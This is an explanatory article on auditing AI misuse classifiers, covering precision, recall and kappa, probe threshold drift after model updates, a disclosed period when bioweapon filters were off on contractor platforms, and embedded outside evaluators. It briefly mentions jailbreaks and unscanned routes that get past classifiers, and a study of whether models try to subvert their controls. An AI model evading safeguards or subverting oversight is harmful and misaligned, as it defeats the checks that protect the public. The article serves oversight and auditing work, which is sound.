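|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Recall | 95% | 8.7% |
| MCC | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Precision barely changes because only about one of the 1,000 mistakes falls on a flagged request. Mistakes may well be more common among flagged requests, which tend to look dangerous. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, measured precision would rise to 13%, a moderate error compared with the large drop in recall.

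In a sample of 10,000 unflagged requests, the same error rate would produce about ten apparent misses. Several people could reread all ten, which would remove most of the false ones with little effort. But finding real misses that the first reader took for harmless would require a second reading of the whole sample.

Kappa is useful here for measuring agreement between two people when neither is the standard of truth, which is what Cohen designed it for. If two reviewers each recognise every harmful request in the million but independently mislabel 0.1% of the benign ones, they agree on 99.8% of requests. Their kappa is only 0.09, because most of the requests that one calls harmful the other calls benign. The low kappa correctly indicates that their labels are not good enough for counting misses.

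People disagree far more on harder material. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 18 language models to harmful requests written in Bengali and English. Two native speakers independently labelled 300 of the answers. Their kappa was 0.586 for safe versus unsafe, and 0.286 on a four-way scale that separated partly harmful answers from fully harmful ones. If each speaker called about half the answers unsafe, a kappa of 0.586 means they disagreed on roughly one answer in five.

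The AI model that judged all the answers had a kappa of 0.666 with one of the two annotators, so it agreed with that person more than the other human did. It may simply share that annotator's view of where harm begins, so the higher agreement doesn't show that it is more accurate than people. Islam and colleagues also compared two safety classifiers with the AI judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a kappa of 0.667, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 had 0.014, almost no agreement beyond chance. Labelling noise could explain a gap of a few hundredths but is unlikely to explain one this wide, and an auditor who knows how often the labellers disagree can tell the difference.

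### Changes over time

An estimate also goes out of date. Some misuse classifiers are probes, small models that read the main model's internal activations, so an update to the main model changes their input. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probe or threshold. They made 18 such comparisons using public models. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of them and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

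The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A 15-fold rise in false alarms would cut the precision of the million-request classifier from 8.7% to 0.6%. The finding applies only if a developer leaves the threshold unchanged after an update, so an auditor should ask which model version each figure comes from and whether the developer has reset the threshold since.

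A developer can easily notice a rise in false alarms, because the flag rate rises with it. A fall in recall is much harder to see. If recall in the example dropped from 95% to 50%, perhaps because a new jailbreak had spread, the number of flags would fall from 1,095 to 1,050, and ordinary daily variation could easily hide that. Precision would fall from 8.7% to 4.8%, and fresh labels on 400 flags would probably reveal the change, but a drop in misuse could have the same effect. Sending the same kinds of planted requests every month lets the auditor distinguish the two explanations, at least for the kinds of misuse the auditor thought to plant.

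### Traffic the classifier never sees

Everything so far concerns requests that reach the classifier, but Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that many had not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic.

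Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in that period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. The review is reassuring about the transcripts that staff read, but how reassuring it is about the rest depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, which is again the problem of counting misses.

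No score calculated on scanned traffic could have revealed the gap. Precision, recall and MCC would all have been the same with or without those 133 million exchanges. The recall that matters for safety is

overall recall = share of harmful requests that the classifier scans × recall on scanned requests

If a tenth of harmful requests arrive by an unscanned route, a recall of 95% on scanned traffic falls to 85.5% overall. The loss is far larger if people who intend harm seek out that route. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

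Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An auditor can look for such gaps without labelling any requests, by comparing the number of requests the models answered with the number the classifier scored for each product and account type. The count of answered requests has to come from a system that the classifier's settings can't affect, such as the servers that run the model. Planted requests are a good second check if the auditor sends some through every route, including those that only staff and contractors use.

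### What outside evaluators can see

These checks require data that the public doesn't have. For example, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. That figure alone doesn't show what share of the bans were mistakes or how many people misused the service and kept their accounts.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026), but it cannot veto their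 reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

A developer's right to redact can keep important evidence out of a published audit. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That assessment concerned the pace of AI research, but an audit of misuse classifiers could face similar redactions, because detailed results on which attacks get through would help attackers.

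OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists safeguards, monitoring systems and the models' alignment among the things they will evaluate. At least two of the projects concern the models' own conduct rather than misuse by users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

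An auditor can assess a misuse classifier without an employee's full access, but the developer would have to supply the number of requests answered, scanned and flagged on each route, let the auditor plant requests, and allow somebody to label random samples of flagged and unflagged traffic. The labelling is the sensitive part because it means reading private conversations, nearly all of them innocent. As a compromise, the auditor could draw the samples and the developer's reviewers could label them, with an outsider relabelling a few hundred flagged cases under a confidentiality agreement. Kappa between the two sets of labels would then measure how well the reviewers and the outsider agree on what counts as harmful.
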